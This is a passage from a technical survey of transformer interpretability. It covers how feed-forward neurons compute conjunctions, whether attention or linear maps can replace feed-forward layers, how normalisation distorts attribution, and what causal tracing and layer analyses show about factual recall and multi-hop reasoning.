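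In this model, a feed-forward layer's output was usually a blend of many neurons' contributions, not the single entry that the word "memory" can suggest. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

The 25 strongest examples also show little about what a neuron does at lower activations. Barez and colleagues explain that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each of a layer's vectors as a combination of a few features.

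Recent work suggests that neurons are more useful units of analysis than researchers had come to think. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task that required getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. Both results are compatible with some neurons having more than one meaning.

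Many newer models compute the activation differently. In the gated layers of Llama 3, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the incoming vector, but the neuron still outputs a fixed vector scaled by that activation.

### Conjunctions don't add up path by path

A neuron can detect that two features are present together. At the position of "Music", let *a* be 1 if the current token is "Music", and let *b* be 1 if the vector carries the mark "preceded by Beats", which a previous-token head can write. A neuron whose key responds equally to both features, with a constant of −1.5, computes

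$$n = \max(0,\; a + b - 1.5)$$

| Text | *a* | *b* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple headphones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple Music | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beats headphones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beats Music | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The neuron fires only for "Beats Music". Neither word has an effect alone, so their combined effect of 0.5 is not the sum of their separate effects. When the neuron fires, its value could add a direction that represents the company to the name's vector, an early step in enriching that vector with facts.

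The same holds for smoother activation functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, which outputs small negative values for negative inputs instead of zero. With GELU, either feature alone lowers the neuron's activation by about 0.05 relative to having neither, while both together raise it by about 0.45.

This is a problem for any account that adds up contributions path by path, as the expansion of the two-layer attention-only model does. Here *a* reaches the neuron through the residual connection and *b* through a head, and the neuron's output has no natural division between them. Removing either feature lowers the output by the full 0.5, so the two effects add up to 1.0, twice the actual output. Starting from neither feature, adding just one gives 0, so those effects add up to 0. Assigning 0.25 to each path gives the right total, but it is a convention and doesn't predict what happens if either path is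 missing.

It also shows how the two directions of activation patching can give conflicting results. Restoring only the "preceded by Beats" feature in a run that lacks both features has no effect, so the feature looks irrelevant, even though deleting it from the intact run removes the neuron's whole output.

For a fixed scale in the final normalisation, each neuron's output still adds its own term to the logits, as in the decomposition that Ferrando and colleagues write out. Tracing that output back to individual tokens requires an extra assumption. If we hold fixed which neurons fire, the example neuron's output for "Beats Music" is *a* + *b* − 1.5, which is linear. But the −1.5 can't be attributed to either path, and for "Apple Music" the same formula gives −0.5, when the actual output is 0.

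### Could attention heads replace feed-forward layers?

Given how much harder feed-forward layers make the analysis, it would be convenient if they were dispensable. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that attention heads can do the same computation. Their construction works for the activation function SiLU, which is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

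The construction adds one token to the prompt, the bias token, and gives each neuron its own attention head. A mask lets every position attend only to itself and the bias token. If *z* is the neuron's input at some position, the head scores that position 0 and the bias token −*z*. The softmax turns these scores into weights of *σ*(*z*) and *σ*(−*z*), where *σ* is the sigmoid function, not a standard deviation. The value at the position is *z* times the neuron's output weight vector, and the value at the bias token is zero. The head therefore outputs *z* *σ*(*z*) times that vector, which is exactly what the neuron would have written.

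For the conjunction neuron, *z* is 0.5 when both features are present. The head gives its own position a weight of 0.62 and outputs about 0.31 times the neuron's value. Scaling SiLU's input up and its output down by the same factor *k* approximates max(0, *z*) to within 0.28/*k*. A similar rescaling of SiLU approximates GELU to within about 0.02.

A feed-forward layer with 6,400 neurons becomes 6,400 attention heads, each with an internal dimension of 1. In the 48-layer GPT-2, each layer gains 256 times the 25 heads it already has, for a total of 307,200 new heads. The number of weights hardly changes, because each new head stores only the two vectors that the neuron had. The attention mask is less standard. Huben and Morris also show how to build it into the QK weights, but this adds one entry to every vector for each position in the prompt, makes the result approximate and, by their own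 account, trains poorly.

The proof also has a gap in how it handles whole transformers. It adds an entry to every vector to mark the bias token and assumes that layer normalisation leaves that entry unchanged. Ordinary layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of all the entries, so it would change this one. The gap looks repairable, at least for RMSNorm, where the extra entry only changes the scale by a constant factor that the learned weights can compensate for. The theorem also doesn't cover gated layers such as those in Llama 3.

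The attention heads that replace the feed-forward layers don't move information between words. Each one does the same computation as a single neuron, so the conversion only rewrites the feed-forward computation as attention. It gives no reason to ignore the neurons in a trained model.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, claims that feed-forward layers have a function that attention can't take over. According to the abstract, they create directions outside the linear span of the token embeddings, which no stack of attention layers can do. (The span of a set of vectors is every vector one can make by scaling and adding them.) If this were right, it would conflict with Huben and Morris, who claim the opposite.

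Cirrincione's proof shows that attention with residual connections is linear to first order, meaning that a very small change in the input produces a proportional change in the output. That is true of every smooth function, including a feed-forward layer with GELU, so the proof doesn't establish a difference between attention and feed-forward layers. Cirrincione acknowledges in a remark that softmax attention is non-linear overall.

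Attention doesn't stay within the span of the embeddings either. If all the embeddings in a prompt lie along one direction and *W*<sub>OV</sub> rotates that direction by 90 degrees, the head's output is at right angles to every embedding. Cirrincione's own theorem on residual connections and rank collapse uses an example of this kind, in which vectors that all lie along one direction span two directions after the attention layer.

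With the attention weights fixed, attention is linear in the vectors it reads and can't compute a conjunction, so any conjunction must come from how the weights depend on the input. Cirrincione says that attention generates non-linear features less efficiently than feed-forward layers do. This is plausible, since Huben and Morris need a separate head for every neuron, but the paper doesn't prove a bound on the difference in efficiency.

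### Are transformers nearly linear from layer to layer?

Another way to play down the feed-forward layers is to argue that non-linearity matters little in practice. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the vectors that enter a layer with those that leave it, and found that a single matrix could predict one from the other almost perfectly. Let *X* and *Y* hold the vectors before and after the layer, one row per token, centred and scaled so that the squares of all entries in each add up to one. Their linearity score is

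$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_{A} \lVert XA - Y \rVert^2$$

where *A* is the matrix that predicts *Y* best. The score is the share of the variation in the outgoing vectors that a linear map can explain. It was about 0.99 in models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM.

Most of the reported score comes from the residual connection. If a layer's update is small, the outgoing vector resembles the incoming one whatever the layer computes. Suppose the update is a tenth as long as the incoming vector and no linear map can predict any part of it. The best linear map then copies the incoming vector unchanged, and the score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A layer could therefore reach the reported score even if its update were entirely non-linear.

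Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem themselves, finding that the updates were short compared with the residual stream. Linearity fell significantly when they subtracted the incoming vectors and scored only the updates. They concluded that the linearity is less straightforward than it first appears.

Small updates can still add up. If 48 layers each added an update of this relative size, at right angles to everything before it, the updates would account for 38% of the final vector's squared length. The score also averages over tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map failed badly on a few tokens. A neuron that fires only for "Beats Music" would produce such errors but barely affect the average.

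Another limitation is that the matrix *A* acts on each position separately, so it can't move anything between positions. If every layer had a score of exactly 1, the vector at "by" would depend only on the token "by" and its position, and the model would name the same owner for every company. The measure counts as error any content from "Beats Music" that reaches "by" and can't be predicted from the vector already there.

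Pruning experiments give more direct evidence about what a model can do without. Removing a few of the most linear layers did little damage, and replacing those layers with linear maps trained to imitate them did even less. So some individual layers are close to redundant, but this doesn't mean one could replace all of them at once.

Training results suggest that the non-linear part is useful. The full residual stream gradually became less linear during pretraining, although fine-tuning on specific tasks made the updates more linear in all seven models tested. In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of neighbouring layers to point the same way. The updates became less linear, the opposite of what one would expect. The average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for a model with 650 million parameters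 and from 41.1 to 42.8 for one with 150 million. The researchers hypothesise that the models made up for the smaller differences between layers with more non-linear processing.

Later papers have mostly built on near-linearity without testing it further. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that process images as well as text, and also calculates it without the residual part. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites the near-perfect fit as a reason to treat each step between layers as approximately linear, and fits a linear operator to each topic. In a related approach, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) splits the change between two layers into a rotation that lines up their vectors and a remainder, which it treats as the non-linear steps of a deduction. The method explicitly assumes that deduction is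 non-linear, so its results aren't independent evidence for the split.

A linear map can therefore closely approximate what happens to most of a vector in one layer, but it poorly captures what the layer adds, and the model's prediction depends on these additions across layers.

### How normalisation links contributions that look separate

Even without feed-forward layers, contributions to the residual stream wouldn't simply add up, because every layer reads a normalised copy, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Suppose a vector consists of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. If normalisation scales the vector to length 1, the next layer reads the contributions at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. Without the second contribution, it would read the first at strength 1, although the first hasn't changed.

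Researchers often ignore this change in scale when they measure how much a head contributes to the output. In direct logit attribution, they divide the head's output by the scale recorded in the original run and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. In the example, the measured effect of removing the second contribution includes the loss of 0.8 in its own direction, but not the increase from 0.6 to 1 in the other.

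Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in the smallest GPT-2. They compared each head's attribution with its true effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. Across 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect.

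They also removed normalisation from GPT-2 models of all four sizes. Removing every normalisation step at once broke the model, so they replaced the varying scale with a fixed average in one place at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement. The resulting models had an attribution error of exactly zero. On text filtered to resemble the training data, their prediction loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. But on unfiltered text, the largest model without normalisation was so overconfident on a few sequences that its average loss rose from about 2.4 to 130.

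This suggests that GPT-2 models can work without the non-linear part of normalisation for most of their predictions, at least after some retraining. The original models do use it to control how confident their predictions are. For example, neuron 3144 in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium writes a large vector that has nearly the same effect on every logit. Adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the neuron seems to do almost nothing when measured by direct logit attribution. But the large vector increases the scale by which the final normalisation divides, which shrinks every other contribution to the logits. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 2, halving that gap lowers the probability of the leading token from 0.88 to 0.73.

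Baroni and colleagues tested this neuron and two similar ones by replacing their activations with average values. The loss rose in the original model, most of all for neuron 3144, and didn't change in the model without normalisation.

Normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) took individual heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and replaced each head's output with the output it produced on other text. On the tokens where a head normally had the largest direct effect, a change in the scale of the final normalisation partly made up for the loss. Measuring only the change in the final output would therefore underestimate the head's contribution.

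But normalisation is probably not the main obstacle for every method. Attribution patching is a fast substitute for activation patching that estimates the effect of a swap from the slope of the output, as if the network were linear around the current input. Many researchers had blamed normalisation for its errors, but Baroni and colleagues found that it was no more accurate in a version of the smallest GPT-2 without normalisation. They concluded that other non-linearities are likely responsible. The conjunction neuron shows how such an error can arise. When "Music" is present and "Beats" is absent, the neuron is off and its slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts that adding "Beats" would do nothing, when it would turn the neuron on.

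## How do facts named in a prompt become an answer?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to combine a subject, "Beats Music", with a relation, "is owned by". Researchers have mainly used causal tracing and attention knockout to study how this happens.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves its internal vectors. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model loses track of which company the prompt is about. The third run repeats the second but restores one saved vector, at position *i* and layer *ℓ*. The effect of that vector is the recovery in the probability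 of the right answer:

$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P(\text{Apple} \mid \text{noise},\; h_i^{\ell}\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Apple} \mid \text{noise})$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.60 to 0.05, and restoring the vector at "Music" in layer 15 raises it to 0.35. The effect of that vector is then 0.30. The same procedure works for the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer.

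The feed-forward layers somewhat before the middle of the network had a large effect at the last token of the subject ("Music" in the example). Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that these layers store facts. They tested this by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer to make the model give a different answer. The edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers and generalised best at layer 18.

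Successful edits are weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than they seem. Hase and colleagues later showed that a fact can also be changed by editing weights where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Such edits can also change answers to other questions about the same subject. In *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model edited to make the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain also gives answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. When his name comes first in the prompt, its vector is the same whatever question about him follows, so the edit's change to that vector can affect the answer to any of those questions.

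### Enrichment, relation transfer and extraction

Causal tracing finds vectors that hold useful content, but it doesn't show at which layers that content moves to the last position. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout. They took 1,209 factual prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly, and blocked the last position from attending to the subject or to the rest of the prompt. They blocked attention across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because content blocked at only one layer could pass at the next.

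Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions, which hold the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, but at earlier layers. The order of these effects was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

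By that time the subject's vector has changed a lot. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject position and counted how many of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%, far more than at other positions. The share was only about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2.

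Most of this enrichment comes from the early feed-forward layers. Setting their output at the last subject position to zero for ten consecutive layers reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The feed-forward layers can't yet select the right attribute at "Music", because the question comes later in the prompt.

The selection happens when the last position attends to the subject. Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention layer's output at that position by the embedding matrix and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer produced a match for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer did for 31.3%. The rate for attention layers fell to zero when the last position could attend only to the first token, so the matches weren't due to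 chance. The rate was still 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject position.

The heads can extract an attribute even when it is not the subject's most prominent one. In these cases the answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted, and first in the attention output. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate dropped by up to half.

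Some of the knowledge needed for this last step is in the attention weights. Geva and colleagues read each head's *W*<sub>OV</sub> as a table over the vocabulary, as in the one-layer model. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's table ranked the answer in the top ten for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The table is approximate because heads in these models read enriched vectors, not raw embeddings.

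For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers would first add many facts about the company, including "Apple", to the vector at "Music". Attention would then bring the relation from "owned" to "by". Finally, in the upper layers, a head at "by" would attend to "Music", and its output would promote "Apple" above the other attributes.

This account fits about two thirds of the prompts by the extraction measure. For the rest, no attention layer had the answer as its top token, although several layers together could still have contributed to it. The sample contains no wrong answers, so it can't show which step fails when a model gets a fact wrong.

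### What the last position contributes by itself

In the three-step account, the relation acts mainly as a query that selects information from the subject's vector. *Relation Also Knows* proposes that the relation also supplies candidate answers. The paper repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject. Restoring outputs at the last relation token had an average effect of 2.23% in GPT-2 and 3.15% in GPT-J, compared with 0.06% or less at every other position. In Llama 2, the effect was only 0.06%, but still the largest of any position.

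The researchers then collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted how many appeared among the top 50 tokens at the last relation position. In GPT-2, the proportion of answers that appeared rose steadily until layer 36 and then levelled off. Blocking the feed-forward layers reduced it much more than blocking attention did. Feed-forward layers may therefore be filling the vector at "by" with the names of possible owners, while the vector at "Music" collects facts about one company.

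The rise in candidates is hard to interpret, however, because the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt. As one company becomes the model's answer, other companies are likely to rise in the ranking too, whether or not the model uses them. The editing results give more direct support. A method that changed weights at this later point, where the vector can reflect both subject and relation, was over 30% better than earlier methods at preserving the subject's other relations.

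### Other models and other languages

Feed-forward layers may play different roles in different model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 17 models, each on 100 facts it had completed correctly. Causal tracing again pointed to early feed-forward layers at the last subject token in GPT and Llama models, but to early attention layers in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The main DeepSeek example was a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek's outputs, so the Qwen and DeepSeek results are not independent.

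A follow-up test by Choe and colleagues gave conflicting results. They restored a vector but left the output of one type of layer in its noisy state. If that type of layer mattered, much of the recovery should have disappeared. This happened with the early feed-forward layers in GPT and Llama, but hardly at all with the early attention layers in Qwen and DeepSeek. They concluded that the test didn't suppress attention enough. They instead set outputs to zero over five layers and counted tokens related to the subject, and the results again favoured early attention in the Qwen-based models.

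Even if early attention matters more in Qwen, the attention heads may not store the facts in their weights. A head has to bring "Beats" to "Music" before any layer can recognise the company there. Zeroing early attention would prevent this, so the related tokens would disappear even if feed-forward layers held all the facts. Still, the experiments show that other models may not share the balance found in GPT-2.

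Recalling a fact in a language other than English adds a step. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts expressed in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. For example, when the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the logit lens showed the English answer rising from about layer 10 and reaching the top at layer 21 on average. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

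The model answered correctly in 21.3% of all cases. In about a fifth of the errors, the English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it. In the rest, the model didn't find the English answer either. Lu and colleagues traced part of this failure to find the answer to the transfer of the relation. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the last position in 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages.

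A logit-lens reading in English could simply mean that English tokens lie closest to a language-neutral concept, so Lu and colleagues also intervened on the model. They averaged its vectors over prompts that explicitly asked for a translation, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. When the middle layers had the right English answer, this raised the share of correct final answers from 40% to 68%. This is good evidence that finding the fact and putting it into the right language are partly separate steps, since a general translation signal improved the second without supplying any facts.

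### Questions with a bridge entity

Some questions require the model to recall one fact to find another. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has two hops. The first leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is called the bridge entity.

The simplest account is that the model works through the hops in order, in successive layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this pattern in several models. The bridge entity appeared in early layers, and later layers then resolved the second hop. The wording of such questions makes this possible. "Performer" comes before "Imagine", so the vector at "Imagine" can already reflect what the question asks about the song.

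Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". The researchers found this step in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another, which they computed with a replacement model. They could also manipulate the step.

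*ADAG* (2026) put the same question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It grouped the model's active components into clusters, labelled each one, and changed their activity one cluster at a time. Changing many of the clusters hardly affected the output, leaving the probability of "Austin" at around 95%. Changing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability. Changing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22% and "Atlanta" to 12%.

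Falling back on "Texas" is what one would expect if the model goes from city to state and then from state to capital, because without the second step it is left with the state. But since Dallas and Texas are strongly associated in ordinary text, a model that recalled several things about Dallas at once and then selected the capital would also fall back on "Texas" if it could no longer select. The neuron experiments by Arora and colleagues slightly favor the first explanation, because changing neurons for the step from city to state changed the final answer.

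### Why the second hop can come too late

If the hops do run in order, the second fact must be available in layers after the first hop finishes. Suppose feed-forward layers 5 to 15 can add the capital to a vector that represents Texas. In "The capital of Texas is", the vector at "Texas" represents the state from the start and passes through all eleven layers. In the Dallas question, the vector at "Dallas" might represent Texas only after layer 12, which leaves three layers that can add the capital. If it represents Texas only after layer 16, none are left, and the model fails even though it stores both facts.

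Biran and colleagues suggest that models get some two-hop questions wrong because they identify the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact that the second hop needs. They tested this with back-patching, which takes a vector from a late layer and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run. If the vector already represents the bridge entity, the model gets another chance to use its earlier layers on it. Back-patching improved performance on multi-hop questions, as the explanation predicts. This shows that some late vectors hold content that earlier layers could have used, but that content may have been part of the final answer rather than the bridge entity.

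### Answers that appear before their bridges

Most evidence for the hop-by-hop account comes from two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Relation Also Knows*, studied longer chains in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They selected questions from MQuAKE, which has up to four hops per question, keeping those for which GPT-J or Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and every single-hop question. They used Patchscopes to translate the vectors at two positions into words, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

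If the model resolves the hops in order, the first bridge should appear at the subject before the final answer appears at the end of the question.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge at subject | GPT-J: answer at last position | Llama 3: first bridge at subject | Llama 3: answer at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.4 | layer 8.4 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 3.6 | layer 5.1 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
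| 4 | layer 5.4 | layer 9.5 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appeared more than a layer before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. With three hops, the answer on average preceded the second bridge, by 2.8 layers in Llama 3 and 0.2 in GPT-J, but not the first.

Individual questions show the same trend. Among questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure is based on 116 questions.

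Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that extends the three-step account of single facts. Early feed-forward layers recall many possible entities at once, including ones that belong to later hops, and later attention layers extract the one that fits the question. Recall happens at the last position as well as at the subject. For example, a question that ends by asking for a capital could bring up several capitals there before the model has identified the country. They write the probability of the final answer *e*<sub>n</sub>, given the prompt *x*, as a sum over possible paths *π*:

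$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One of these paths goes through every bridge in order, and another leads directly from the wording of the question to the answer. On this view, two-hop reasoning looks orderly because the first path is usually the most probable. The direct path would explain shortcuts, in which a model answers the full question correctly but gets one of the individual facts wrong. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after losing the fact needed for the first hop.

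### Does the order of appearance show the order of computation?

Layer-order inversion depends on the first layer at which Patchscopes can name an entity, a measure that is sensitive to chance. Liu and colleagues point out that in shallow layers the method can produce random output that includes frequent names, such as those of countries and cities. If random output at each layer had a 5% chance of containing a certain name, the name would turn up at least once in the first five layers 23% of the time, and the measure would use that chance appearance. An answer that is a common place name could therefore seem to appear earlier than a bridge entity that is an obscure person.

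To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. The inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained, but it shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 when they applied the filter to each question separately and to 0.2 when they applied it to the whole dataset. In GPT-J, the first bridge still came well before the answer.

Even if information does appear in early layers, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing single activations in a normal run with activations from a noisy run. In GPT-J, replacements in early layers near the end of the question had a larger effect than replacements at the subject, and this effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacements near the end had a much smaller effect than replacements at the subject. The early signal at the last position therefore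 has a weaker effect in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion.

The causal mask prevents an early guess at the last position from helping the model find the bridge at the subject, so the guess can only affect the final choice. Liu and colleagues compare this early guess to intuition, but acknowledge that this interpretation is still a hypothesis.

A late appearance isn't conclusive either. Later layers could use the bridge in a form that Patchscopes can't translate, so the model may use it before it is readable. The bridge also doesn't have to reach the last position if the model resolves the next hop elsewhere.

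The results count against the strict hop-by-hop account, in which every correct answer requires each bridge to appear first, but the model may still use bridges often. Back-patching can't settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues can also explain it by saying that the inserted vector makes early layers more likely to recall the answer. A more decisive test would replace the bridge inside the model, for example Texas with California, and check whether the answer changes to Sacramento. If it did, that would show that the model used the bridge on that question. If the answer stayed the same, that would suggest a direct path.

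### Knowing both facts but failing to join them

The question sets in *Layer-Order Inversion* also show how often models fail to combine facts they get right individually. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts, cover only questions for which the model got every single-hop fact right.

| Hops | GPT-J: full question correct | Llama 3 8B: full question correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
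| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

It is hard to find out why a model trained on web text can know two facts but fail to combine them, because nobody knows exactly which combinations it has already seen. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, such as "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1". The dataset had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, and the model saw every fact on its own in training. It also saw 273,600 two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, but these used only 95% of the facts.

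After long training, the model reached perfect accuracy on new combinations of facts from the 95%. It also improved considerably on questions whose first hop came from the other 5%. But when the second hop came from the 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned that fact individually.

The explanation is that the model uses the two facts in different layers. The logit lens showed that the bridge had formed by layer 5, at the position of the first relation, and that the layers above handled the second hop. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix could predict this last stage almost perfectly for single facts but did worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation. Training on a single fact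 therefore teaches the lower layers to look it up from a word in the prompt, but doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up from an internal vector.

This reproduces, under controlled conditions, the problem of the second hop coming too late. The researchers substantially improved results on the failing cases by further training the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of words. A looped model achieved a similar improvement without this extra training. It uses the same weights for its top four layers as for its bottom four, so a fact the lower layers have learned is also available higher up. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second hop came from the 5%, and 84% when both did. A looped Llama-style model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata reached 74% and 62% in the same two cases.

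In the looped model, the vector for a bridge at layer 5 closely resembled the same entity's vector at layer 1 when the entity appears in the prompt. Their cosine similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero. The ordinary model had learned two unrelated ways to represent the same entity, depending on whether the entity appeared in the prompt or had to be inferred.

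Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a simpler remedy for this mismatch. Models trained only on single facts, such as *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, failed to get from *a* to *c*. They succeeded on simple versions of the problem when the training data also included the trivial task of repeating the bridge, *b* → *b*. Lin and colleagues call this addition an identity bridge.

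Even a one-layer model that can't carry out two steps succeeded. This model gives every token equal attention and has no non-linear function, so each token adds its own scores to the possible outputs. A made-up example shows how such a model can succeed. It has two chains, *a*₁ → *b*₁ → *c*₁ and *a*₂ → *b*₂ → *c*₂, and two relations, *r*₁ and *r*₂.

| Input | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
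| *b*₁ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *r*₁ | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| *r*₂ | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| *a*₁ + *r*₁ | 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| *b*₁ + *r*₂ | −1 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| *a*₁ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The last three rows are sums of the rows above them. The relations determine only whether the output is a bridge or an answer, and the entity determines which bridge or which answer. The model answers the two-hop question in the last row correctly because *a*₁ has a score of 1 for *c*₁, although no training example links them. If that score were zero, *c*₁ and *c*₂ would tie at 2.

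The identity bridge produces this extra score indirectly. Training on *b*₁ → *b*₁ and on *b*₁ with *r*₂ gives *b*₁ high scores for both itself and *c*₁. Training on *a*₁ with *r*₁ requires *a*₁ to have a high score for *b*₁. Lin and colleagues prove that, for this simplest dataset with many entities, the solution that training favours reuses *b*₁'s pattern of scores for *a*₁, so *a*₁ also has a high score for *c*₁. Without the identity bridge, *a*₁ has equal scores for all the answers and the model fails.

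The model therefore answers the two-hop question correctly without finding the bridge, because it has learned a direct association from *a*₁ to *c*₁. This shortcut stops working when a subject has several possible answers. If *a*₁ leads to different answers through nine first relations, it has to favour all nine. Adding up scores can't select the one that goes with a particular relation, because that would require detecting the combination of subject and relation. In the experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. This happened in the one-layer model and also in GPT-2, Llama-style, Qwen-style and Gemma-style transformers, although these have the layers and non-linear functions to do better. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standard transformers also tend to learn the shortcut.

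Penalizing large weights more strongly during training recovered much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2. It also moved the vector for *a* with *r*₁ closer to the vector for *b*, so these models may have been doing something more like two real steps.

Large language models probably learn the equivalent of an identity bridge from ordinary text, because it gives them plenty of practice in repeating words. To check whether these models also use the shortcut, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then asked two-hop questions, such as where a novel's author was born. They also tried prompts that left out the author, such as "the novel was born in the city of". The probability of the right city rose on these nonsensical prompts too for questions the models had learned to answer correctly, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong.

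## What do the early, middle and late layers each contribute?

When a model recalls a fact, early feed-forward layers add related information to the subject's vector, and later attention layers extract the answer. Researchers have looked for a similar division of labour that holds for any text. The simplest test is to delete or move a layer and see how the predictions change.

### Deleting and swapping layers

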